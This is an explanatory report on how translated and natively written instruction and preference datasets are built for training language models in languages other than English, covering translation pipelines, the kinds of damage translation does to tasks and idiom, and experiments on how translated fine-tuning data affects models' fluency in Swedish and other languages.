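# Translated and natively written training data for aligning language models in languages other than English

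## Instruction data, preference data and where non-English versions come from

A large language model first learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. After this pre-training it can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or carry out requests. Developers therefore train it again on a far smaller collection of examples that show how an assistant should behave. This later training is a large part of alignment, which means bringing a model's behaviour into line with what its users want. Most of the examples are in English. For other languages, developers have usually machine-translated the English ones, and less often asked native speakers to write or judge new ones. Translation was already common practice when Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* that they knew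 of no earlier work that had systematically compared native and translated data for this kind of training.

### Two kinds of data

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a training method that uses both kinds of data. Hired labelers wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. The researchers then collected rankings of the model's outputs and used those for further training. Human evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

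Instruction data consists of pairs of a prompt and a written answer. For example, the prompt "Write a short note thanking my neighbour for watering the plants" might be paired with a friendly three-sentence note. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on such pairs. For a prompt x and a recorded answer y, it adjusts the model to lower −log P(y | x), which makes each token of the answer more probable. In the set-up of Chen and colleagues, only the answer's tokens count towards this quantity, so the model learns to write the clumsy phrases in the answers but only to respond to those in the prompts.

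Preference data consist of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. In the neighbour example, one answer is the short note, the other is a page of formal thanks, and the label favours the note. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score r. If y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the other, the usual training loss is −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.05 if the preferred answer scores three points higher, and rises above 3 if it scores three points lower. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that SFT produced.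 This training passes on to the assistant whatever the labellers valued or overlooked. Speakers of different languages may well disagree about how long and how formal a note of thanks should be.

### Why translation became the default

By the spring of 2023, large open instruction datasets existed in English. The Alpaca dataset had 52,000 examples, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed instructions written by people. The Dolly dataset had another 15,000, written by employees of the software company Databricks. Few other languages had similar datasets, but machine translation could produce them for dozens of languages at once.

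Li, Koto and colleagues (2023) built *Bactrian-X* by translating the 67,000 prompts of Alpaca and Dolly into 51 languages with Google Translate, for about $10,000, and having ChatGPT answer them, for about $3,000 more. Including English, the dataset has 3.4 million pairs in 52 languages. It cost roughly $250 a language, or less than half a cent a pair. Two months later, Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Okapi*, extended Alpaca to 158,000 English examples and had ChatGPT translate all of them into 26 languages, including Telugu, Nepali and Kannada. They also saw an advantage in having the same content in every language, because it made results comparable across languages.

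There was also some evidence that translated data helped. In *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) translated Alpaca into eight languages and compared models trained on various mixtures. Models tuned only on English data generally did very badly on prompts in Bulgarian, Russian or Chinese. Those tuned on a multilingual mixture no larger than the English set were much more robust, and the researchers recommend small multilingual data, "even created with machine translation", over a full English set. However, they compared translated data with English data, which leaves open how translated Bulgarian examples would compare with examples written by Bulgarians.

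For many languages, nobody could have made that comparison. When Zhang, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) built a Danish assistant for *Lessons Learned from Training an Open Danish Large Language Model*, they found no native instruction or preference data of any useful size, even though Danish has billions of words of text available for pre-training. The largest natively written multilingual collection contained fewer than 100 Danish examples. They therefore trained on 3.7 million Danish pairs, nearly all of them automatic translations, and noted that the effects of such data were not yet well understood. Some of the English originals had been generated by a language model. In *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026) still write that for many languages there is often "no practical alternative" to translated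 datasets.

### From fully translated to natively judged

"Translated" covers several procedures, which can be ranked alongside natively written data by how much of the work native speakers do. In the procedure that involves them least, a machine translates both the prompt and the answer. In the next, the prompt is translated, but a model generates the answer directly in the target language. In the third, people correct the translations. Native speakers write the examples themselves in natively written data, and for some datasets they also judge the answers.

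Okapi's instruction data is fully translated. Lai and colleagues translated the answers as well as the prompts because they worried that ChatGPT's made-up claims, biases and arithmetic mistakes might get worse outside English. Working in English first left translation as the only difficulty. They applied the same reasoning to preference data. For each of 42,000 prompts per language, a model that had been through SFT produced four answers in the target language. ChatGPT translated these into English, then ranked the translations for correctness, coherence and naturalness. No native speaker took part, and ChatGPT judged the naturalness of its own English translations, so a stilted Hindi answer would not be ranked lower for its style if the translation read smoothly.

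Lai and colleagues report that RLHF generally improved on SFT, but the gains were small. The largest average gain was 2.5 points, on a test of commonsense inference where the stronger of their two base models rose from 47.1 to 49.6. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions where guessing gives 25 per cent, their other base model averaged 27.1 per cent before any of this training and 26.9 after all of it. Both models had 7 billion parameters, dated from 2022 and 2023, and are weak by present standards. ChatGPT also translated the tests, using the same prompt as for the training data, so they were poorly suited to exposing translation defects. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), a paper on preference training in several languages at once, calls the early results poor and notes that multilingual models without any preference training outperformed these systems.

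Bactrian-X took the other course with its answers. Li and colleagues translated the prompts only, partly because translating the much longer answers would have cost more, and partly because they expected translated answers to sound foreign and to follow non-native answer styles. So within one summer two teams with nearly the same English material made opposite bets: Lai and colleagues worried more about wrong content, Li and colleagues more about unnatural language. Neither tested the choice, and Li and colleagues explicitly left the comparison to later work. They did ask native speakers to grade a sample of the ChatGPT answers in six languages. In Arabic, Indonesian and Chinese more than 80 per cent received one of the two upper grades out of four. In Tamil and Burmese a considerable share fell into the lower two. An answer generated in the target language can only be as good as the generating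 model's command of that language, and in April 2023 that command was uneven. (Strictly speaking, these answers are neither translated nor native, since a model wrote them.)

Corrected translations are less common. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes one example, though it is test data rather than training data. The Aya Evaluation Suite contains 200 Dolly prompts that the team translated automatically into 101 languages, and people then edited the translations for six of those languages. Editing can fix the wording, but it cannot add questions that an English-speaking author would never have thought to ask. The team dealt with content separately, by selecting prompts that made sense across cultures.

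The main example of natively written data is the Aya Dataset, with 204,114 prompts and answers from fluent speakers of 65 languages. Contributors also rated the quality of prompts and answers on the project's platform, which provides a modest example of native judgement. They rated one example at a time, whereas reward models are normally trained on choices between two answers.

A dataset may fall at several points on this scale because its prompts, answers and labels can have different origins. For example, Okapi's ranked answers were generated in the target language and judged in English.

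### Translationese

Li and colleagues hoped to avoid translationese, the traces of the source language that make a translation differ from text first written in the target language. Gellerstam (1986) popularised the term in *Translationese in Swedish novels translated from English*, which compared word frequencies in novels written in Swedish with those in novels translated into Swedish.

Kunz and colleagues repeat Gellerstam's classic example. English often combines an adjective with a general noun, as in "a silly thing happened". A translator can render this word for word as *en fånig sak hände*, which a Swede will understand, but *något fånigt hände*, "something silly happened", is more idiomatic. Because English has so many such phrases, the noun construction is more common in translated novels than in original Swedish ones. Translationese in this sense is a difference in how often constructions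 appear, and Gellerstam did not regard it as a sign of poor translation in general. Later research, which Kunz and colleagues summarise, found that translations tend to be more explicit than their originals, simpler in vocabulary and syntax, and more conventional in style. Machine translation narrows the range of words and word forms further. Recent language models translate with more variety than dedicated translation systems, but classifiers still distinguish their output from human writing almost perfectly.

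People are worse than classifiers at telling translations from original texts. The readers Tirkkonen-Condit tested in *Translationese* could not readily do it, and their guesses depended on how often they met words and constructions peculiar to the target language. Each sentence in a translated training dataset may be acceptable even though the dataset as a whole contains few of the expressions that native writers use all the time, and someone who reads samples to look for errors will not notice that these expressions are scarce.

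Chen and colleagues list other defects besides translationese in their 2024 paper. Translation introduces errors and can ruin some tasks. For example, a request to correct the grammar of an English sentence makes little sense once a machine has translated the sentence, because it may well have removed the mistake. Even a flawless translation carries the knowledge and culture of the people who wrote the original.

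### Two opposed expectations

One line of thought suggests that such defects should mostly not reach the finished assistant. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chen and colleagues summarise as the idea that a strong model already has its abilities from pre-training and SFT mainly teaches it the format of a response. Chen and colleagues also cite later work by Ghosh and colleagues, which found that SFT does not add to a model's knowledge at the current scale. On this view, a few thousand awkward Swedish sentences would do little harm to a model trained on a great deal of Swedish.

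The training objective gives a reason to expect the opposite. SFT makes the exact wording of the recorded answers more probable, so a model trained on translations should end up writing text that reads like a translation. Kunz and colleagues cite a 2025 study that points this way, in which Li and colleagues (a different group from the Bactrian-X team) had annotators mark unnatural passages in translations by language models. Li and colleagues found a good deal of translationese and traced it to translationese in the training data. However, the models in that study were translating, while an assistant answering a Swedish question has no English sentence to follow.

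The two expectations conflict less over knowledge than over language. If SFT teaches form and little else, an answer about American tax law in the Swedish training data need not displace what the model knows about Sweden. But form includes phrasing, tone and the structure of an answer, so even someone who accepts the hypothesis could expect translated answers to affect how a model writes. The hypothesis also relies on sound pre-training in the language concerned. According to research that Kunz and colleagues cite, large portions of the web text used for pre-training are themselves translations, especially in languages with little text online. In those languages, the model may have learned from less native writing.

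Chen and colleagues make the disagreement testable by treating translated instruction data as sufficient if a model trained on them produces output of similar quality to that of a model trained on native data. This quality is hard to measure because many multilingual tests are also translated from English. A model that has picked up English content and phrasing may score no lower on a test with the same features.

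## How an English dataset is translated, and what each step changes

Developers who translate an English dataset choose and trim the source, translate the prompts and answers, leave untranslated whatever has to stay in English, and filter the results. If the dataset has labels, developers also decide whether to keep those labels. An invented example will show what translation into German can change. The English prompt is "My neighbor Susan watered my plants over Thanksgiving. Write her a thank-you note that opens with a rhyming couplet." The recorded answer is "My plants are happy, my plants are green, / you're the best neighbor I've ever seen! I owe you one. Come by for leftover turkey."

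### Choosing the source

Licences rule out much English material before anyone looks at its content. In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) built a collection in English and four other European languages. They considered 59 existing datasets outside mathematics and programming, and excluded 45 because of their licences or origins. Some of these datasets have a permissive licence but contain text from proprietary models such as GPT-4, whose terms of service forbid using their output to train competitors. An OpenAI model wrote the answers in Alpaca, for example, so they are unusable as they stand under that rule. When only part of a dataset had this problem, the team regenerated that part with open-weight models, which anyone may download and run.

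Developers then trim the remaining data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a Welsh chat dataset that began as an English one from NVIDIA. The developers removed 64,157 examples in which the model talks about its own identity and another 12,924 that were not in English, which left 259,750. They also kept only the first question and answer of each conversation. Removing the identity examples makes sense because a Welsh assistant should not introduce itself under another model's name, but without the later turns, the data no longer show how to handle a follow-up question.

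The choice of source also determines what the examples are about. *The Art of Asking* (Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2025) started from 187,000 English prompts typed by real users around the world, and translated samples of 10,000 into each of 12 languages. The reference to Thanksgiving in the invented example comes from this step, before any translation.

### Translating prompts and answers

Chen and colleagues always translated prompts and answers separately, and so did the developers of Jupiter-N. This is simple to automate, but the system translates the answer without access to the prompt. In the example, only the prompt shows that the neighbour is a woman. German has a masculine and a feminine word for neighbour, so a system given only "you're the best neighbor" may well use the masculine form for Susan, *der beste Nachbar*.

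Developers disagree about how much text to translate at once. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA stopped translating line by line because of quality problems and now translates each record whole, which requires a model that can handle long inputs. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) instead splits passages into sentences, because language models tend to omit or cut off parts of long texts. Splitting keeps the translation complete but removes context, so the system cannot match the tone or form of address it used in the previous sentence.

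Translating with a language model brings another risk, since the text is often itself an instruction and the model may respond to it as well as translate it. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026), which adapts a test for AI agents to other languages, describes a model that was supposed to translate a question into German but produced Italian and added the answer.

Baiamonte and colleagues put more human work into this step than most. For each target language, a native or near-native linguist wrote the translation instructions and helped choose the model. A second expert then judged a batch of samples blind, and the team revised the instructions until the reviewer was satisfied. Even so, some English words have no single counterpart. *BHASA* (2023), a test suite for Southeast Asian languages whose prompts were translated with native speakers, reports two ways to say "summary" in both Indonesian and Tamil.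 A dataset with thousands of summarising tasks may use one almost exclusively because the translation system defaults to it.

### Protecting code, labels and formatting

Some parts of an example must not change in translation, so the Jupiter-N developers instructed their translating model to copy code, web addresses and mathematical formulas exactly. Without such a rule, translation can break code. In *EuroAlpaca* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026), a database query that begins "SELECT name, age" in the English answer begins *ZGJIDH emri, mosha* in the Albanian translation, which no database can execute.

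Sant and colleagues translated Alpaca Cleaned, a corrected edition of Alpaca with 51,760 examples, into 50 European languages and regional varieties. They first used a language model, Gemma 4, to sort the English examples, and fixed rules overrode some of its decisions. In 54.0 per cent of the examples, the prompt and answer could both be machine-translated. In 24.6 per cent, at least one field had to stay as it was. The remaining 21.4 per cent needed a new task in the target language.

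This protection makes the examples correct again, but it applies to whole fields, so it also leaves in English some text that should be in the target language. In the Albanian example, the description of what the query should retrieve stays in English along with the query, although an Albanian user would presumably have written it in Albanian. In a Spanish true-or-false task, the instruction stays in English so that the answer can remain "True".

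### Filtering, and keeping or discarding labels

Most filters look for obvious failures. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) applies typical rules to Spanish translations of pre-training text. It discards a translation if a classifier detects the wrong language in the first 500 characters, if the translation has fewer than ten characters, or if it is more than ten times as long as the original. It also discards translations less than a fifth as long as the original, unless the original is very short. For low-resource languages (those with little digital text), *Kakugo* (2026) sets the upper limit at 25 times, because models split these languages into far more tokens and a tighter limit would have discarded correct translations. A clumsy German thank-you note of normal length would pass all these tests.

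Sant and colleagues checked more closely by having Gemma 4 examine each translated example as a whole for contradictions and overly literal phrases, and correct what it could. But the same model had already sorted the examples and rewritten some of them, and the researchers acknowledge that its ability in small languages such as Latgalian and Friulian limits the quality of the result. Baiamonte and colleagues had two human annotators grade 50 or 60 entries per dataset and language. The annotators gave good marks to between 76 and 100 per cent of those from the translated datasets. A sample of 50 from, say, 14,409 German summarising examples is enough to expose a common error, but hardly enough to show that certain constructions are overused throughout.

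With preference data, developers often translate both answers and keep the English label. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, using Google Translate for each of six languages, but warns that such translations are often noisy. A safety label should usually stay correct even when the translation is clumsy, because a stilted refusal to help with a crime is still the safer answer. Keeping a label that rewards style is riskier. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning, had people confirm that the right answer was still right after translation. In a few cases, two answer options were identical after corrections, which would make the label on a preference pair meaningless.

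### Four kinds of damage

After all these steps, the answer in the invented example might read: *Meine Pflanzen sind glücklich, meine Pflanzen sind grün, / du bist der beste Nachbar, den ich je gesehen habe! Ich schulde dir einen. Komm vorbei für übrig gebliebenen Truthahn.* This translation contains four different errors or possible errors.

| English | Invented German translation | Damage |
|---|---|---|
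| "green" and "seen" | *grün* and *habe* | The task no longer makes sense: the prompt asks for a rhyme and the answer has none |
| "leftover turkey", after Thanksgiving | *übrig gebliebenen Truthahn* | Content about the source country |
| "I owe you one" | *Ich schulde dir einen* | Literal phrasing: a German would more likely write *Du hast was gut bei mir* |
| "you" | *du* | Forced choice: the English does not reveal whether the two neighbours use *du* or *Sie* |
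| "the best neighbor" | *der beste Nachbar* | Forced choice of gender, made wrongly because the system did not see the prompt |

Sant and colleagues found many examples in which translation made the task unworkable. One English prompt is a request for words that rhyme with "cat". In the German translation, the request is for rhymes with *Katze*, and the answer is *Fledermaus*, *Ratte* and *Hut* (bat, rat and hat), none of which rhyme with it. Another English prompt is an instruction to correct "You was late to the party". The French translation of that sentence contains no error, so the answer repeats it unchanged. A model trained on this example would learn to leave sentences alone when asked to correct them. In a Spanish example, the request is for a five-letter word that begins with d and ends with s, but the answer is *Vestido* because the English answer was "Dress".

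Of the 11,088 examples that Sant and colleagues set aside for rewriting, 42.3 per cent depended on English grammar or spelling and 21.4 per cent on counting or choosing letters. Rhyme and sound accounted for 5.8 per cent, idioms and proverbs for 3.7 per cent, and puns and other wordplay for 3.5 per cent. These figures are a model's judgements about a single dataset, and they may be somewhat too high because the pipeline also counted an example as untranslatable when it could not read the model's answer. Small models trained on the uniformly translated version of the dataset became worse at following instructions that a program can check.

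Rewriting such tasks can also fail. Sant and colleagues present a Catalan haiku as a successful replacement, but its lines have four, seven and four syllables, while the English original has the usual five, seven and five.

Even a perfect translation keeps content about the source country. Mora and colleagues give the example of a question about food for Thanksgiving. If the German version says *Erntedankfest*, the German harvest festival, the answer lists bread, fruit, pumpkin and potato dishes instead of the American menu. But the two festivals play different roles, so in a more thorough adaptation the researchers replaced Thanksgiving with Christmas, which matters more in Germany but makes the prompt a different question. Baiamonte and colleagues made a smaller change in their newly generated dialogues, giving American characters names that suited each language.

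Literal phrasing is translationese in the narrow sense. In the example, a reader can work out what *Ich schulde dir einen* means, and every word comes from the English.

When the target language forces a choice that English does not, the translator has no English wording to copy. German speakers normally use *du* with friends, family and children, and *Sie* with strangers and in formal settings. Neighbours may use either, so the *du* in the note could be right. It becomes a problem when a translation system makes the same choice in thousands of examples, or switches between the two within one answer. In Japanese the choice is harder to avoid, because it affects verbs as well as forms of address. "I ate" is *tabeta* in the plain style and *tabemashita* in the polite one, so a translator must choose a level even for a sentence that addresses nobody. Japanese also has respectful and humble verbs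 for some relationships.

*GAIA-v2-LILT* counts incorrect formality and honorifics as a form of translationese. It helps to treat these errors separately from literal phrasing, because an idiomatic translation can still address a stranger too informally. The choice of formality also affects prompts. In the examples from Sant and colleagues, "Generate" becomes the informal *Erstelle* in German and "Edit" becomes the informal *Modifie* in French. Whether translation systems tend to follow English norms of politeness in these choices is a separate question.

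### Why strong models still translate literally

Translation involves a trade-off between fluency and accuracy, and accuracy usually takes priority, according to research summarised in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026). A strong language model can therefore produce an odd-sounding phrase such as *Ich schulde dir einen*, even though it was trained on an enormous amount of German.

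*Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the study of translations by language models that Kunz and colleagues cited, looked for the cause in how models learn to translate. The researchers collected 200 English documents from news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and an online forum, and 100 German documents from news and the forum. Five models translated the English texts into Chinese and the German ones into English: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the general model Mistral-7B and two versions of ALMA, a model built for translation. The researchers tried different prompts with the two GPT models, which brought the total to nine set-ups and 2,700 translations.

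Three professional translators marked every passage that sounded unnatural, either because a phrase was too literal or because the sentence kept the structure of the original. Li and colleagues counted a document as having significant translationese if the marked passages made up more than a fifth of it. On average, 45.0 per cent of the translations into Chinese and 51.1 per cent of those into English had significant translationese. Among models given a plain request to translate into Chinese, the larger ALMA model had the lowest share, at 36.0 per cent, and Mistral-7B had the highest, at 76.0 per cent. Sentence structure caused more of the errors than single phrases did. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the shares may well be lower for current ones.

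Asking GPT-4 for a natural style did not reliably reduce the share of affected documents, which rose from 50 to 53 per cent in one comparison. Asking it to translate first and then polish its own translation reduced the share from 43 to 25 per cent. GPT-4 could evidently produce more natural wording than it did when asked only to translate.

Li and colleagues then measured the perplexity of the translations under Llama-3.1-8B, a model that had only been pre-trained. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)), which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. Translations in which people had marked more translationese tended to have higher perplexity. For instance, the German *mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen* was translated as "gain more quality of life", which had a perplexity of 620.5. The polished version, "improve the quality of life",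 had a perplexity of 27.6. So pre-training seems to make a model assign higher probability to natural wording, and something later must override this tendency.

The researchers attribute models' literal translations to supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to translate from pairs of texts. Many of these pairs come from the test sets of earlier translation research, and their reference translations are often literal too. When the three translators examined 500 instances from ALMA's training data, they found that more than a fifth of the text was unnatural in 40.4 per cent of the English–Chinese instances and 34.2 per cent of the German–English ones. A model trained on such pairs learns to follow the source closely when it translates.

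To test this, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 polish the reference translations in a training set of 31,621 pairs. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the polished pairs, on the original pairs, and on GPT-4's direct translations. The third condition checked whether any improvement came only from imitating a stronger model. Polishing lowered perplexity by an average of 7.8 points for Chinese and 7.7 for English, while the direct translations brought no consistent gain. The professional translators also ranked the output of the Llama version trained on polished pairs best. Its average rank in Chinese was 1.4, against 2.3 for the originals and 2.2 for the direct translations. In English the ranks were 1.7, 2.3 and 2.0.

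The team also tried discarding the training pairs with the highest perplexity, which required fewer resources. Removing the worst 20 per cent improved both naturalness and estimated translation quality, but removing far more made both worse.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning data shape how literally a model translates, because only the reference translations changed, not the base models or source sentences. The evidence is less direct for GPT-4, whose training data the researchers could not inspect, and they accept that pre-training and reinforcement learning may also contribute. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure because, as Mora and colleagues note, a model that saw many translations in pre-training may assign translationese quite a high probability. The human rankings do not have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

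### Translating only the prompt

Bactrian-X avoided translated answers by having a model write the answers directly in the target language. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) contains a template in which one model translates an English prompt and then answers it in the target language, with instructions to be culturally appropriate. Mora and colleagues instead translated the prompts with an in-house system, had Gemma 3 write the answers, and used a language detector to remove answers in the wrong language.

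When the model writes a new answer from the prompt, it has no English answer to follow, which removes the main source of literal phrasing. In the invented example, it could write a new couplet, such as *Meine Blumen blühen, grün ist jedes Blatt, / wohl dem, der so eine Nachbarin hat!* ("My flowers are blooming, every leaf is green, / lucky the person with a neighbour like this!"). This restores the rhyme, and because the model has read the prompt, it uses the feminine *Nachbarin* for Susan. The model still has to guess between *du* and *Sie* further on, but it can use the same form throughout.

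Problems in the translated prompt remain when a model writes a new answer to it. The prompt may still be about Thanksgiving, and the model may well suggest turkey. Some tasks that translation broke do work again. For example, a request for rhymes with *Katze* (cat) can now get good answers, such as *Tatze* (paw). But if translation has removed the error from a sentence that the model is asked to correct, a new answer can't repair the task.

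An awkward prompt may also affect the answer. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) had German and Spanish speakers memorise a task and then describe it in their own words, so that translationese in the prompt could not influence the output. Mora and colleagues offer some evidence that a prompt's wording matters. They had Gemma 3 make translated prompts sound more natural, then measured the change by edit distance, the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer text. The prompts changed by 0.24 on average and the answers by 0.64. However, the model chose its words with some randomness, so two answers to an identical prompt would also have differed. The answers to the improved prompts were also no more natural by perplexity, which was 2.48, compared with 2.46 for answers to the original translations.

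The generating model may also have learned translationese in its own training. For their summarising tasks, Baiamonte and colleagues translated the source documents and had a model write new summaries in the target language. With this method, the model has no English summary to imitate, although it may still copy phrases from the translated document.

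## What translated training data does to fluency and idiom

Researchers test trained models to find out whether stiff phrases in a translated dataset make a model write stiffly. Some measure which of two phrasings a model assigns a higher probability. Others have models write thousands of texts and compare the vocabulary and sentence structure with those of texts by native writers.

### How a minimal pair test works

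A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect. "The key is on the table" and "The key are on the table", for example, differ only in the verb. The researcher computes the perplexity of each sentence and counts the pair as correct if the better sentence has the lower perplexity. Accuracy is the share of correct pairs, so random choice would give 50 per cent. When researchers write that a model prefers a sentence, they mean only that it is more predictable to the model.

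Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly*, applied this method to idiomatic Swedish. One pair contrasts *Låt oss ta en titt*, a word-for-word translation of "Let us take a look" that a Swede will understand, with the more idiomatic *Kom så kollar vi*, literally "come then we check". Both are grammatical, so learning only Swedish grammar would not lead a model to favour either.

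The method needs no human judge once the pairs exist, and it works on pre-trained models that cannot yet hold a conversation. But it measures how predictable a supplied phrase is to a model, not how often the model would write that phrase itself. The two Swedish sentences also differ in nearly every word, so they are not a strict minimal pair.

### How a model learns idiomatic Swedish

Kunz studied three models. Two use the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 design. Kunz trained one from scratch on about 25 billion tokens of Swedish web text, and trained the other, which already had English pre-training, on the same text. The third is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that AI Sweden had trained further on Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

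Kunz used two existing datasets as a baseline for correct Swedish. DaLAJ yielded about 20,000 pairs with real errors from learners' essays, and ScaLA yielded 1,153 pairs in which one sentence has two words swapped or a word missing. Kunz also built two new datasets for idiomatic Swedish with help from student assistants.

One of Kunz's datasets contains 479 Swedish idioms, each with one word changed. The Swedish idiom for comparing things that are not comparable is *äpplen och päron* (apples and pears), and the wrong version replaces the pears with *apelsiner* (oranges), as in the English idiom. The idiom for sensing trouble refers to *ugglor i mossen* (owls in the bog), and the wrong version replaces the owls with rats. Kunz also marked a subset of idioms that have no exact counterpart in English or German.

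The other dataset has 967 pairs from *Svenskan går bananer* ("Swedish goes bananas"), a popular book by Alexander Katourgi that contrasts English-sounding translations with more natural Swedish. The translationese versions average 5.09 words and the idiomatic ones 4.41. Longer sentences may contain more small, easily predicted words, which lower perplexity because it is averaged per token. Kunz therefore made a stricter subset in which both sentences have the same number of tokens and the annotators agreed that the idiomatic one was clearly better. Because models split words into tokens differently, this left 98 pairs for the small models and 134 for the large one.

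The models learned grammar before idioms. The original Llama 3, officially an English model, already had more than 95 per cent of its eventual accuracy on the grammar tests before AI Sweden's additional training. The small model with English pre-training reached 95 per cent of its final accuracy on ScaLA, a grammar test, after about 1,300 training steps, but needed 11,600 for the idioms. The 8B model's preference for idiomatic sentences over translationese developed last. The small models never learned this preference well, and finished at 58 and 69 per cent on the stricter subset.

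Rarity explains part of the delay. By Kunz's count, the average idiom in the dataset occurs 5,766 times in the Swedish web text, while *inte för allt smör i Småland* ("not for all the butter in Småland") occurs only 1,269 times. The 8B model got it wrong at first and right later, perhaps because its odd wording is easy to memorise. Some of the remaining errors are arguably not errors. Swedes recognise *glad i hatten* ("happy in the hat", meaning drunk) but seldom use it, so a model may be right to assign it a low probability.

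Prior training on English did not make the Swedish less idiomatic. The small model trained on English first scored 81.8 per cent on the idioms, compared with 63.2 per cent for the one trained only on Swedish. That model had also seen more text in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of English, but it is evidence against the simple idea that a model sounds foreign because it learned English first.

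Even the 8B model still preferred some Swedish phrasings that follow English. For "I enjoy drawing", it preferred *Jag njuter av att rita*, which uses the dictionary equivalent of "enjoy", to the more natural *Jag tycker om att rita*. For "hidden costs", it preferred *gömda kostnader* to the correct *dolda kostnader*, although *gömma* normally means to hide a physical object. These errors were present before any SFT.

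### What SFT on translated conversations changed

Kunz then trained the two small models on 456,780 translated conversations. The English originals came from Smol-Smoltalk, a dataset generated by language models for training small assistants. Gemma 27B translated them under instructions to make the Swedish as natural and idiomatic as possible, and the 20 conversations inspected showed little obvious translationese. The 8B model already had an instruction-tuned version, which its developer had trained on another English dataset, OpenHermes 2.5, translated into Swedish with GPT-3.5.

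The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after SFT.

| Test | 135M, Swedish only | 135M, English first | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All idioms | 63.2 → 48.5 | 81.8 → 68.4 | 94.1 → 88.9 |
| Idioms without an exact English or German counterpart | 62.0 → 40.0 | 77.0 → 59.0 | 92.0 → 84.0 |
| Idiomatic Swedish against translationese, equal length | 58.2 → 50.0 | 69.4 → 50.0 | 82.1 → 59.7 |
| Learners' errors in word choice | 77.2 → 72.6 | 85.6 → 80.6 | 90.2 → 87.5 |
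| Learners' other errors | 88.8 → 86.6 | 92.7 → 92.4 | 94.7 → 94.1 |
| Swapped or missing words | 90.0 → 86.4 | 95.8 → 93.9 | 98.6 → 98.2 |

On the translationese pairs, the 8B model fell from 110 correct out of 134 to 80, and both small models ended up at chance. The 8B model's grammar score hardly changed, and its word choice score fell slightly more. A developer who checked only for grammatical errors would have missed most of the damage. The fall also came early in SFT, which suggests a somewhat smaller translated dataset would not have prevented it.

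These scores depend heavily on which pairs are included. When Kunz required the same number of words instead of the same number of tokens, 285 pairs remained, and the 8B model scored 61.4 per cent on them before SFT, compared with 82.1 on the token-matched pairs. On all 967 pairs, it scored 48.9 per cent before SFT and 35.4 after. The drop is more reliable than the scores themselves, because each model was tested on the same pairs before and after SFT.

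But Kunz did not train any models on native Swedish conversations for comparison, so the experiment does not show whether translation or SFT itself caused the fall. Kunz points out that idiomatic language is more common in speech, whereas the instruction data are formal and often technical. Training on half a million formal explanations written natively in Swedish might also lower the probability a model assigns to *Kom så kollar vi*. Kunz cites research in which English models' grammar scores improved after SFT, which suggests that SFT need not harm a model's language. However, that research concerned syntax and word forms, which barely changed in the 8B model.

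There is no experiment that trains the same base model on native and translated datasets of equal size about the same subjects, and hardly any native Swedish instruction data exist for one. Some evidence comes from Norwegian, where *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) reports that even a small amount of translated SFT data made the final model measurably less fluent.

### The influence of the English sentence

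Copyright prevents Kunz from publishing the book pairs, which also lack the English originals, so Kunz and colleagues built an open dataset from 600 English subtitle sentences. Each sentence comes with a translation by OPUS-MT (a small dedicated translation system), a translation by GPT-5 and a more idiomatic alternative by a native speaker. The annotators picked sentences in which OPUS-MT had produced translationese, so the dataset shows what kinds of problem occur but not how common translationese is.

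In one subtitle, a speaker says a house has "good bones". OPUS-MT translates this into Swedish as *Den har bra ben*, which loses the meaning. GPT-5 writes *Den har bra grundförutsättningar* ("it has good basic prerequisites"), which keeps the meaning but not the image. An annotator suggests *Den har bra stomme*, which uses the word for a building's frame. "Poor little thing" becomes *Stackars lilla sak*, although Swedes use *sak* only for objects and would normally say *Din stackare*. The annotators rated GPT-5's version as good as the human alternative in about 40 per cent of cases and better in another 6 per cent, so translation has improved considerably, but idioms are still a problem.

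Kunz and colleagues then compared the OPUS-MT and human versions under 16 models with between 270 million and 12 billion parameters. When given only the Swedish sentences, the models preferred the human version in 46 to 58 per cent of pairs. When the prompt also contained the English sentence and a request to translate it, most of them preferred the OPUS-MT version more often than before. AI Sweden's base model, for example, preferred the human version in 56.7 per cent of pairs without the English and 43.0 per cent with it. Adding five preceding lines of dialogue raised that to 51.3 per cent.

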